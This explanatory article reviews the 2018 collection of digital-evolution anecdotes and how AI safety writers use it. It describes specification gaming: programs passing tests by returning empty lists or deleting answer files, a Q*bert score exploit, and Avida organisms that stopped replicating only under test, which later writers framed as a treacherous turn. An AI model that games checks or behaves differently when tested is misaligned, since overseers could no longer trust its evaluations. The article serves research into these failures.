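# "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution": the 2018 collection of anecdotes and its use in AI safety

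## How the collection was made and what it contains

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is a collection of 32 stories from people who run evolution inside computers. In each story, evolving programs, robots or simulated creatures did something the researchers had not expected. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune of Uber AI Labs and Dusan Misevic, a researcher in Paris, organized the project. They posted a first version online in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the final one in 2020. Many of the stories concern programs or creatures that scored well on the literal objective without doing what the researcher wanted. Writers on AI safety call this behaviour specification gaming, and they have drawn examples from the collection since it first appeared.

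Uber announced a research arm called Uber AI Labs on 5 December 2016, along with the purchase of Geometric Intelligence, a 15-person start-up, as Marinova (2016) reported in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who worked on evolving neural networks, co-founded the start-up. Stanley, Lehman, Clune and Jason Yosinski were the lab's four authors on the paper. Uber closed the lab in 2020.

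### Digital evolution

Evolution needs something that gets copied, copies that differ slightly from the original, and differences that affect how many copies each one leaves. This doesn't require DNA, so it can also happen in a computer, where the "genome" can be any block of data. The computer copies the data, changes bits of it at random, and uses a rule to choose which versions reproduce. A search method that works this way is called an evolutionary algorithm.

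Lehman and colleagues explain the selection rule with a legged robot that has to learn to walk. The researcher starts with a population of controllers, the programs that drive the legs, and a computer measures how far the robot travels with each one before it falls. The controllers that went furthest become parents, their offspring carry random changes, and the trials repeat. The measured distance is the fitness function, the automatic score that determines which controllers reproduce. Horse breeders similarly mate their fastest animals. The procedure rewards only distance, and doesn't specify how the robot should walk or even that it should walk. Engineers mostly use this kind of selection, because they want a particular result.

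Biologists more often run digital evolution without scoring the candidates. In research platforms such as Avida and Tierra, the organisms are short programs that can copy themselves, and they compete for processor time or memory space. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so no one has to rank them. Experimenters can still influence selection. In Avida, for example, organisms that perform certain logical tasks run their code faster. But there is no target design, and the purpose is usually to learn how evolution works.

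A program can surprise the person who wrote it, because for many programs nobody can tell what the outcome will be without running them, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Lehman and colleagues call an outcome surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and creative if it is both new and effective. They grant that evolution has no foresight or intentions. They also ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, since most of the stories look obvious once explained.

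### From lab meetings to an open call

The idea came from a lab at Michigan State University where Clune was a doctoral student. People presenting their experiments there often mentioned funny things that had happened along the way. In a 2018 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Clune recalled that his adviser had just told a particularly good story when Elizabeth Ostrowski, a member of the lab, said that somebody ought to write these stories down. According to the paper's acknowledgements, she suggested this more than ten years before publication.

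Clune also called one story "the one that launched this entire paper". In it, digital organisms in Avida evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in a test environment, and so escaped a filter that would have deleted them. Charles Ofria, who ran that experiment, co-wrote the paper.

For years such stories spread by word of mouth, at conferences and over beers. Clune worried that, as with fishing stories, nobody could be sure how much they had been exaggerated. So he, Lehman and Misevic sent a call for first-hand anecdotes to the digital evolution field's mailing lists. They borrowed the method from Tim Taylor, who had written an earlier article on artificial life by inviting the community to send in material and making the contributors co-authors. The three received 90 submissions and chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author,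 and the final article has 53 authors.

The organizers describe the collection as fact-checked, which in practice mostly means that the original experimenters told or approved their own stories. Many of the stories also rest on published papers. One exception is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, among the best-known cases, which is included although Thompson is not an author. The organizers do not say how they chose among the 90 candidates, beyond calling the selection "greatest hits", so the collection can show that such surprises happen but not how often.

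Few people had published these stories before, partly because the surprise was usually a nuisance. A bug had spoiled the run, or evolution had optimized something nobody cared about, and the researcher fixed the problem and went back to the original question. Surprise is also subjective, which does not suit the tone of a scientific article, and journals expect authors to report only the final, successful experiments. Misevic said in the Software Engineering Daily interview that what went wrong in month five of a two-year project does not make it into the paper.

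Besides preserving good anecdotes, Lehman and colleagues wanted to answer biologists who dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation". Researchers in the field had long told these stories in reply, but unverified stories were weak evidence. The organizers also wanted to pass on practical lessons to people who use evolutionary algorithms. The paper's discussion covers the link to AI safety in one paragraph.

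### What the stories are about

Lehman and colleagues sort the stories into four categories, which they say the material only "roughly" fell into.

| Category | Headings in the final version | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | Simulated creatures bred for speed grew tall and fell over |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | A player of a tick-tack-toe variant won by making its opponents run out of memory |
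| Exceeded experimenter expectations | 8 | A six-legged robot walked without putting a foot on the ground |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | Self-copying programs gave rise to parasites |

Only 11 of the 27 headings deal with badly chosen scores or with bugs. That somewhat understates their share, because a heading can cover more than one story. One heading, for example, covers three separate failures of the same program-repair system. Counted by experiment, the two categories make up about half of the collection. The other half consists of solutions that really worked, or of outcomes that resembled something in nature.

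The six-legged robot belongs to that other half. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a stock of different gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on. Their algorithm kept the fastest gait it found for every combination of the share of time each foot touched the ground. It even found a gait for zero contact on all six feet, a slot the team had assumed would stay empty. Clune told the interviewer that the first author took the entry for a bug and expected to rerun weeks of experiments, until the video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. The gait meets the stated condition in an odd way, but it is also a good one for a robot that cannot use its feet.

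Babak Hodjat was similarly alarmed by results on a problem in which a program must learn to pass on the right one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to contain too few rules to be correct. The experimenters suspected cheating, so they tested one solution on every possible case, and it got them all right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the underlying software evaluated them.

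Thompson's circuit is harder to classify. Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of the lab and depended on quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts with no connection to the main circuit, performance dropped, apparently because they had been affecting the rest electromagnetically. Lehman and colleagues count this as a success beyond expectations, though an engineer who needed the design to work on a second chip might well have considered it a failure.

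Other entries in this category come from art and design. Peter Bentley evolved a table after professional designers had insisted that a computer could not invent one, and the table was built and used for nearly two decades. A set of evolved images won an award in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. While breeding pictures by choosing the parents by hand, Stanley noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and begun to look like the wheels of a car. This led him to novelty search, which he later developed with Lehman. The method selects candidates for being different and sets no objective.

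The biological parallels come largely from systems without a target design. Tom Ray built Tierra in 1990 and expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but the first run that did not crash produced an ecology. Some programs lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead, which made them shorter and therefore faster to copy. Others evolved immunity to these parasites, and some took processor time from them.

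In Avida, Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how organisms evolve the ability to perform a complex task, checking whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved this function, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, an earlier mutation halved the organism's fitness, but a later mutation could complete the function only because the harmful one had come first.

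Misevic's favourite anecdote was about cooperation that persisted when it should have died out. In a system called Aevol, digital organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbours but harmed themselves. When the researchers increased this harm, most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but a few kept them, even in repeated runs. In these populations, the cooperative genes overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed a cooperative gene was likely to disrupt an essential one. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, thought the overlap was an uninteresting artefact of the software, but colleagues at a lab meeting pointed out that overlapping genes exist in nature.

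Some stories fit more than one category. One story filed under biology concerns populations that could evolve their own mutation rate, which researchers expected to improve the results. Instead, the populations evolved to turn mutation off, because most mutations do harm in the short run, and so lost the means to improve later. In the interview, Clune described this as another case of asking for one thing while wanting another, which is almost exactly the definition of the first category.

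### From preprint to journal

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) posted the preprint on arXiv as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. It was written more loosely than the journal version, which renamed the first category from "selection gone wild" to "misspecified fitness functions" and the section on bugs from "Automated Bug Discovery" to "unintended debugging". The first change also altered the meaning, because "selection gone wild" suggests that the process got out of hand, while the later name places the mistake in the score that the researcher wrote.

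Between the preprint and the journal version, one group of stories also moved from the examples of simulator bugs to the examples of misspecified fitness functions. The preprint presented these stories under a single heading. They describe an evolved lens system with a lens more than 20 metres thick, carbon atoms all piled onto one point, and geologically unrealistic rock layers. Either placement is defensible. In the carbon story, the physicists' energy model served as both the simulation and the score, so a flaw in the model affected both.

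Between its first posting and its journal publication, the collection grew from 50 authors to 53 and from 25 headings to 27. Two of the new authors, Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter, were from the University of Freiburg, where a team had evolved a player that exploited bugs in the Atari game Q*bert. The other new story, "Becoming Unbreakable Rather than Better", cites 1994 work by the third new author, Lee Altenberg. It describes evolved programs that fill up with useless code. This code doesn't improve a program's score, but it makes a random change less likely to hit anything important, so the program's offspring more often survive intact.

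By 2020 Clune had moved to OpenAI, and the journal article notes that he did the work at Uber. In the preprint, Lehman and colleagues had called AI safety a "nascent" field and given it a few sentences. In the journal version, they dropped that word, expanded the discussion, and named particular problems from the safety literature, including reward hacking, the usual term for specification gaming when the objective is a reward or score used to train or test an AI system. They also advised practitioners to distrust their fitness functions, watch what the simulated solutions do, and look for loopholes as an adversary would.

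## Reports of evolution exploiting its score or its simulator

### Falling instead of walking

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, then at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature consisted of connected blocks and a small control network that drove the joints, and mutations could change both the body and the network. Sims wanted creatures that moved over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. The first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as well, which carried them further.

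A tall body scores well because it starts with stored energy, which lets it move by falling over without using its joints. When a rigid pole topples, its midpoint moves sideways by about half the pole's height. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre pole therefore averages 10 centimetres per second and a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second.

Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before the test began. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall body could no longer gain speed by falling. Sims described both the problem and the remedy in 1994, but the somersaults come from the later account in the collection. In a second system, also from 1994, two creatures competed for a cube, and taller creatures had to start further back so that they couldn't win by falling onto it.

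Peter Krcah had a similar problem when evolving creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

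Krcah published a paper on the project in 2008, and the details here come from the collection. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Krcah closed the second loophole. Sims had scored jumps by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator rechecks which part is lowest at every moment, the somersault scores low, because a tumbling pole nearly always has one end near the ground.

### Passing the tests without repairing the program

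GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random changes to a program's code and keeps the versions that pass more tests. It needs no formal description of what the program should do, as Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues explained in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). It relies only on the tests, which programmers usually write with human programmers in mind.

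Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, described some of the results in a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list.

To see why this passed, suppose the input is 3, 1, 2, and the test counts the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one.

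| Output | Out-of-order pairs | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Empty list | 0 | No |

An empty list has no pairs to be out of order, so it ties with the correct answer. It beats the 1, 3, 2 returned by a half-repaired program. If the test also requires the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, the empty list fails and only 1, 2, 3 passes. The actual remedy was also to test more, which Weimer noted led to a better repair.

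The same thing happened with a small web server that had a security hole in its code for handling POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. GenProg removed the hole by removing POST support altogether, and the server still passed all five tests. When a sixth test was added, GenProg produced a good repair.

In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the test gave every candidate full marks. Lehman and colleagues trace this story to the work on low-level code that Schulte, Forrest and Weimer described in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). Unlike in the sorting case, where the tests worked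 as written but checked too little, a candidate here broke the test itself.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. Weimer advised asking of every test, "Can the empty program pass it?", and asking the same about a program that runs forever and one that always crashes. GenProg had already produced both kinds. Some versions slept indefinitely, which got around a limit on processor use because sleeping used no processor time. When the team tested repairs to PHP, a programming language, two pieces of testing software had different rules for reporting errors, and a program that always crashed counted as a pass.

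Weimer, who had built the tool, told these stories publicly five years before the collection. But he told them in hindsight, in a part of his talk he labelled "the fun part", and they don't show how common such patches were, which later studies measured.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves in the test

In an Avida experiment, Charles Ofria studied how populations cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate robustness against harmful mutations from the extra speed that organisms gain by performing logical tasks, so he did not want the organisms to get faster. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

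Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had received the same input numbers in every test, and some mutants stopped copying themselves when they read those numbers. An organism that isn't copying itself can't be faster than its parent, so the filter let these mutants through. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they performed their tasks and copied themselves quickly. The organisms didn't need to know that they were being tested, because the filter deleted fast mutants that behaved normally in the test and spared those that happened to react to its inputs.

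Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but speeds kept rising because the organisms now used the random inputs to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. Out of 100 such mutants, about 50 would skip the task during the test, look no faster than their parents and survive. Back in the main population, they would perform it about half the time and run faster than their parents. Since the system ran the test only when a mutation occurred, their unmutated offspring would inherit the advantage without being tested again.

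Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This checked organisms' behavior in the main population, so behaving differently in a test no longer helped them.

Ofria told this story to the magazine Discover (2005) long before the collection appeared, and AI safety writers have since compared it to a treacherous turn (an AI behaving well only while it is tested). In the Discover version, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the collection they stopped replicating. Either behavior would have got them past the filter. The Discover version ends with Ofria still unable to stop the organisms adapting; the half-the-time strategy and the final fix come from the collection.

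### Faults in simulators and games

In most of the cases so far, the researchers measured the wrong thing. A sensible measure can also fail if the software that computes it has a bug.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to control the brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted the plane to stop quickly but smoothly, so the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, and they seemed to work even for heavy bombers.

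Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. The controllers were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over, like a car's mileage counter going from 99,999 to zero, and the simulator sometimes recorded no force. It then calculated no stress, so a controller that would have wrecked the plane got a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but the exact fault is not clear from their account, because in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that gets too large becomes "infinity", while whole-number counters roll over. They don't describe a fix. Feldt published work from this project in 1998 and later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

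Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots, made of small cells, to move across the ground. Their simulator advanced in short time steps. To save computation, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. A cell moving down at one metre per second sinks at most a millimetre in a thousandth of a second, but up to a centimetre in a hundredth. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robot energy that a real collision would not, and the robot vibrated its way across the ground.

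The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps. They published a paper on the soft robots in 2013, and the collection includes the story of the vibrating ones. Sims had seen the same type of fault two decades earlier, when some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic added up and shot the creatures through the water. In 1994 he warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any such energy leak, and the system he published that year used a more accurate method that adjusted its time steps to the estimated error.

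Evolution can also exploit a bug in an opponent's program. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tick-tack-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves in a way that let it choose extremely distant squares. It won many games by opening with such a move, because the other programs tried to expand their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a program stores every square, a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically requires room for a trillion of them.

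Nobody had banned distant moves, and the score correctly counted wins under the rules. But the course was about playing the game, and the network won without having to get five in a row. The opponents could have avoided the crash by storing only the occupied squares, though Lehman and colleagues don't mention anyone fixing it. They cite no earlier record of the tournament, so this story depends on the account given to the collection more than twenty years later.

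The Q\*bert case is much better documented, because the researchers reported it at the time. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each one play, and combined the 50 with the highest game scores into the next network. In Q\*bert, one of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of advancing to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and kept awarding points, up to nearly a million before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

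The network scored the million points when the trick worked, but it scored low in 22 of 30 test games and averaged 263,242. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged less than 17,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the bug occurred. People who had worked on the original Q\*bert had not heard of it, although they had made a different version of the game.

Another Q\*bert network repeatedly jumped off the edge next to an enemy, which followed it and died. According to the original paper, this worked because the player loses a life but earns enough points from the enemy's death to gain a new one. The collection instead attributes it to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the lost life. If the first explanation is right, the network was exploiting the game's rules rather than a bug. The researchers didn't need to fix either trick, because they were comparing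 algorithms on a standard set of games, and they listed the exploits among their findings. But a million points is a misleading measure of how well the network plays Q\*bert.

### An odd gait that was a real solution

The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows can look like another of these tricks, since it depended on a detail of the measurement. The robot's feet touched the ground at the start of each simulation, so zero contact was technically impossible. But the simulation did not count the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to flip onto its back.

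Antoine Cully and colleagues had left out the start so that they could judge the steady gait rather than the starting position. Sims had done much the same to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling. After the flip, the robot did walk without using its feet. Cully's team was collecting gaits for damaged robots, so they had no reason to discard the result once they understood it.

A reasonable way to tell an exploit from a valid surprise is to ask whether the researchers would still want the result after seeing how it works, however strange it looks. Feldt could not have used a brake that tears a plane apart, and an empty list is no use to someone who needs sorted numbers.

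The same behaviour can be an exploit or a solution, depending on what the experiment is for. In one study, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push a small box around. Instead, the arm evolved to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside. This would be an excellent solution for someone who needed the box moved, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out what the arm could do without a working gripper. Lehman and colleagues put this result in the same category as the bugs.

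### Why the loophole often comes first

Selection depends only on the score, not on what the researcher intended, so a falling creature and a walking creature with the same average speed have the same chance of leaving offspring. Lehman and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This explains why an exploit survives once it has appeared, but not why exploits appear so often, or before the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues suggest that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler". Falling over, for example, can evolve in small steps because each bit of extra height improves the score a little. Walking requires legs and a control network that work together, and a partial gait may earn no score.

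Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which items were food and which were poison. They changed which items were which every generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

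Valid surprises can arise in the same way. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers with small corrections to the left and right, but many of the robots spun their way to the light. The researchers found that a very large share of the possible control settings produced spinning, while few achieved the delicate balance that the classic design required, so a random search was far more likely to find spinning. Spinning was also a good solution, because it coped better with high speeds and with differences between the robots.

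Simplicity explains the Q\*bert trick less well, because the trick took a particular series of moves that had gone unnoticed in decades of play. The amount of searching probably mattered more. The algorithm played 798 games per round for hours, and a single lucky game could put a network among the 50 that shaped the next round.

Closing one loophole also doesn't make the intended solution easier to find. Krcah's second score excluded the towers but rewarded the somersaulting poles. The same thing happened to William Punch and the physicists whose carbon atoms all ended up in one place. The physicists changed their energy model to rule this out, but the next run produced another solution with an excellent score that violated a different law of physics. They then ended the collaboration.

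## How AI safety writers have used the stories

### The organizers' own link to AI safety

Lehman and colleagues draw the link to AI safety themselves, comparing their badly chosen fitness functions with a common worry among safety researchers that a reward can look sensible and still produce perverse results once a system optimizes it. They offer the stories as examples of how hard it is to predict what an incentive will encourage. They also suggest that people could practice making such predictions by working with digital evolution, since experienced researchers get better at guessing what evolution will do with a given score, though even they see comical results when they start on a new simulation.

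In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) wrote that anecdotes about reward hacking had been "one main inspiration" for the collection. The chapter works through five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Lehman uses their example of an office-cleaning robot, but supposes that evolution produced the robot's controller.

| Problem | How it could arise with the cleaning robot |
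|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It gets where it is going but knocks over a vase |
| Reward hacking | It scores a point for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes |
| Scalable oversight | Its supervisor has time only for a glance, so it hides the mess under a rug |
| Safe exploration | It has to break a vase before it learns not to |
| Robustness to distributional shift | It meets a situation that never came up in training |

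The collection mostly illustrates reward hacking, for which Lehman's example is Sims's falling creatures. Thompson's circuit, which worked only at the temperature of the lab, would also be an example of distributional shift. Evolutionary research had rarely addressed side effects, because its simulated worlds usually contain only what the task requires, such as a maze and a light switch, so a robot has nothing valuable to break.

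Lehman notes that researchers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the fitness function, seeing what evolution does with it and changing it again. A bad first attempt wastes some time in a simulation, but it could hurt someone if a robot were evolving in an office. He leaves open whether evolution raises the same safety problems as mainstream machine learning, which mostly improves a network by calculating which small changes would raise its score.

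### Krakovna's list

In April 2018, a few weeks after the preprint appeared, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted a spreadsheet of 30 examples of specification gaming that listed the evolution stories alongside cases from other kinds of AI. It drew on the collection and on lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Readers later submitted 20 more examples through an online form. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the total at around 60 in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post.

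An archived copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, made in 2021 or later, has 62 entries. Fourteen of them, almost a quarter, credit Lehman and colleagues, twelve as the source and two as the authors. Another three describe cases that also appear in the collection (Thompson's circuit and the two Q\*bert tricks) but credit other people. Many of the remaining entries come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. This partly answers Lehman's question, since programs trained by a different method had found similar loopholes.

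Krakovna tried to leave merely surprising results out of her list of specification gaming examples, so it doesn't include the robot that walked on its elbows. The list does include Thompson's circuit, although Lehman and colleagues had counted it as a success.

According to Krakovna, people who hear one example tend to reply that the researchers could simply close the loophole, but they find this harder to say after seeing 50. Each loophole may look obvious in hindsight, but a designer would have had to think of all of them beforehand. The number of examples doesn't quite prove that loopholes are hard to close, because 50 loopholes in 50 different systems might each have had one easy fix. Cases where a fix led straight to another exploit are better evidence, and the collection has several: Krcah's jumping creatures, the carbon atoms and Ofria's self-copying programs.

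Krakovna also used the list to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has written the wrong reward. A boat-racing program, for example, went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In reward tampering, the reward is implemented incorrectly or the program can interfere with it. Krakovna classed the million-point Q\*bert bug as reward tampering. Lehman and colleagues did not make this distinction, and gave "wire-heading" as another name for reward hacking, though the word usually means taking control of one's own reward signal. Krakovna knew of no real system that had taken control of its reward signal, and thought the systems of the time probably had too few possible actions to do so.

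By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues were treating simulator bugs separately and reserving "tampering" for systems that alter the stored reward itself, or the preferences of the people they are supposed to serve. The Q\*bert player hardly meets this stricter definition, since it only scored points in the game. The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers comes closer, because the test used those files to score it.

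### Do simulator bugs matter outside simulators?

Many of the entries depend on simulator bugs, which the real world doesn't have. A creature that swims by exploiting arithmetic errors, for example, could not swim that way in a real pool. Krakovna and colleagues replied to this objection that the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumes something false and the program exploits the false assumption. They imagine an AI that manages traffic, whose designers never considered that the software running the roads might have security holes.

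The traffic system is hypothetical, but the list includes real cases that support the reply and did not involve a simulator. In one, a genetic algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which generates a regular signal. It instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In another, the owner of a Roomba vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back.

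Krakovna and colleagues also argued that the problem should get worse as algorithms improve, since a good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. Searching for longer can also uncover such exploits. In the tests by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, none of the three Q\*bert runs averaged more than 8,000 points after an hour of training, but the million-point trick appeared in the results after five hours.

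### The Avida case as a treacherous turn

Lehman and colleagues grouped Ofria's organisms with the falling creatures as examples of misspecified fitness functions, and their paragraph on AI safety does not discuss systems that evade tests. AI safety writers later used the story as an example of such evasion. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, noticed it in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the collection. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, used it to answer people who thought a treacherous turn was unrealistic even for a superintelligent machine. He wrote that it had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier.

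In his original argument, from 2014, Bostrom considered developers who test an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment, and release it if it behaves well. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would realize that good behaviour gets it released, and would behave well until people could no longer stop it. In the 2018 Software Engineering Daily interview, one of the collection's organizers described much the same precaution as normal practice, saying that researchers run the optimization in a sandbox and then check separately whether the result is safe. Ofria's filter was a check of this kind.

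Muehlhauser's definition has weaker requirements than Bostrom's. A system must learn to detect when someone is testing it, hide the unwanted property during the test and show it the rest of the time. It needn't understand why this works or wait until it is strong.

The first organisms that evaded Ofria's test fit this definition, because they reacted to the test's fixed inputs. Muehlhauser also includes the later ones in the story, but they don't fit it. After Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms could no longer tell the test from the main environment and passed by luck.

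Repeated testing can catch an organism that performs a speed-boosting task only half the time. Such an organism has a one-in-two chance of passing a single test, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. Repeating the original test would not have caught an organism that reacts to the test's inputs, because it passes every time.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through a similar calculation for an AI coding assistant. They start with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it wants to write insecure code once in use. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code at random on 1% of tasks. Its chance of writing none in 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so if the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned drop below 1 in 20,000. But if the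 assistant can recognize every test, it can pass them all even if it is misaligned, so the odds stay even.

There are good reasons to think it matters that the Avida organisms had no plan. Bostrom's AI works out in advance what a test is for, so it could deceive its testers the first time. Evolution can't anticipate a test, and it produced the behaviour only through a long series of them, each deciding which organisms survived. Ofria also had time to try one remedy and then another as he saw the copying speeds rise, but Bostrom's AI would reveal itself only when remedies no longer worked.

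Kovařík and colleagues accept that the organisms may not have been strategic in the ordinary sense, but they don't think this should reassure a tester much. They compare the case to Vavilovian mimicry, in which a weed evolves to look like a crop because farmers pull up the plants that look different. The weed doesn't reason about the farmer, but the farmer still leaves it in the field. Their argument requires only that a system behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

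*AI deception*, a 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, makes a stronger claim. It cites the organisms as an AI system already observed deceiving its evaluation, and it defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Ofria did believe for a while that his filter was working. But the organisms were pursuing an outcome only if "pursuit" can cover the effects of selection, which stretches the word a good deal.

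The evidence better supports the weaker reading, that selection can produce systems that pass a test and misbehave elsewhere when the test decides which systems survive and differs detectably from ordinary use. Muehlhauser asked readers for other examples in the wild, but few of the replies closely matched. One reader mentioned Volkswagen's diesel cars, but people had written the software that detected emissions tests. Another pointed to a DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to behave well in simulation before it could act in reality. Black-box optimizers, the family of methods that includes evolutionary algorithms, produced something like a treacherous turn in that experiment, but the researchers had built the environment to look for one.

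### Details that changed in retelling

Clune had hoped that writing the stories down would stop them from changing, but some have changed in print too. In both Krakovna's list and the original paper, the player in the Q\*bert cliff trick earns an extra life, but the collection cites a bug instead. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both the paper and the collection, so the collection's version could be a correction. The list's added claim that the player repeats the trick "forever" is an exaggeration, because the researchers limited each game to 25,000 steps.

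In the 2018 interview, Clune described the tick-tack-toe tournament as a timed game of Connect Four. This must be a mistake, because Connect Four players drop their pieces into a small grid and can't choose distant squares. *Specification Gaming Examples* names the right game but calls the distant moves "invalid", which is odd because the board has no edges. It also says the networks that exploited the alternating order of food and poison were classifying images of mushrooms. In the collection, they were learning what to eat, and a mushroom was only an example of something poisonous.

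These slips do little harm, because the exploit stays the same. Changes to the Avida story matter more, since the dispute is about what the organisms were doing. Park and colleagues call them "AI agents" that learned to reproduce slowly during evaluation, whereas in the collection they are digital organisms that stopped reproducing altogether. In Clune's spoken version, the organisms realize that passing the test would get them killed and decide to "play stupid". This tells the story well, but a listener could easily conclude that the organisms had a plan.

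### Later uses

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses two cases that are in the collection. One is the tick-tack-toe player that crashed its opponents. In the other, robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that let them climb walls because of a bug in the game engine. The brief also describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing trash to its handler, and learned to tear the trash into small pieces to get more. A few true stories are enough to illustrate the brief's point that machines respond to incentives much as people and animals do.

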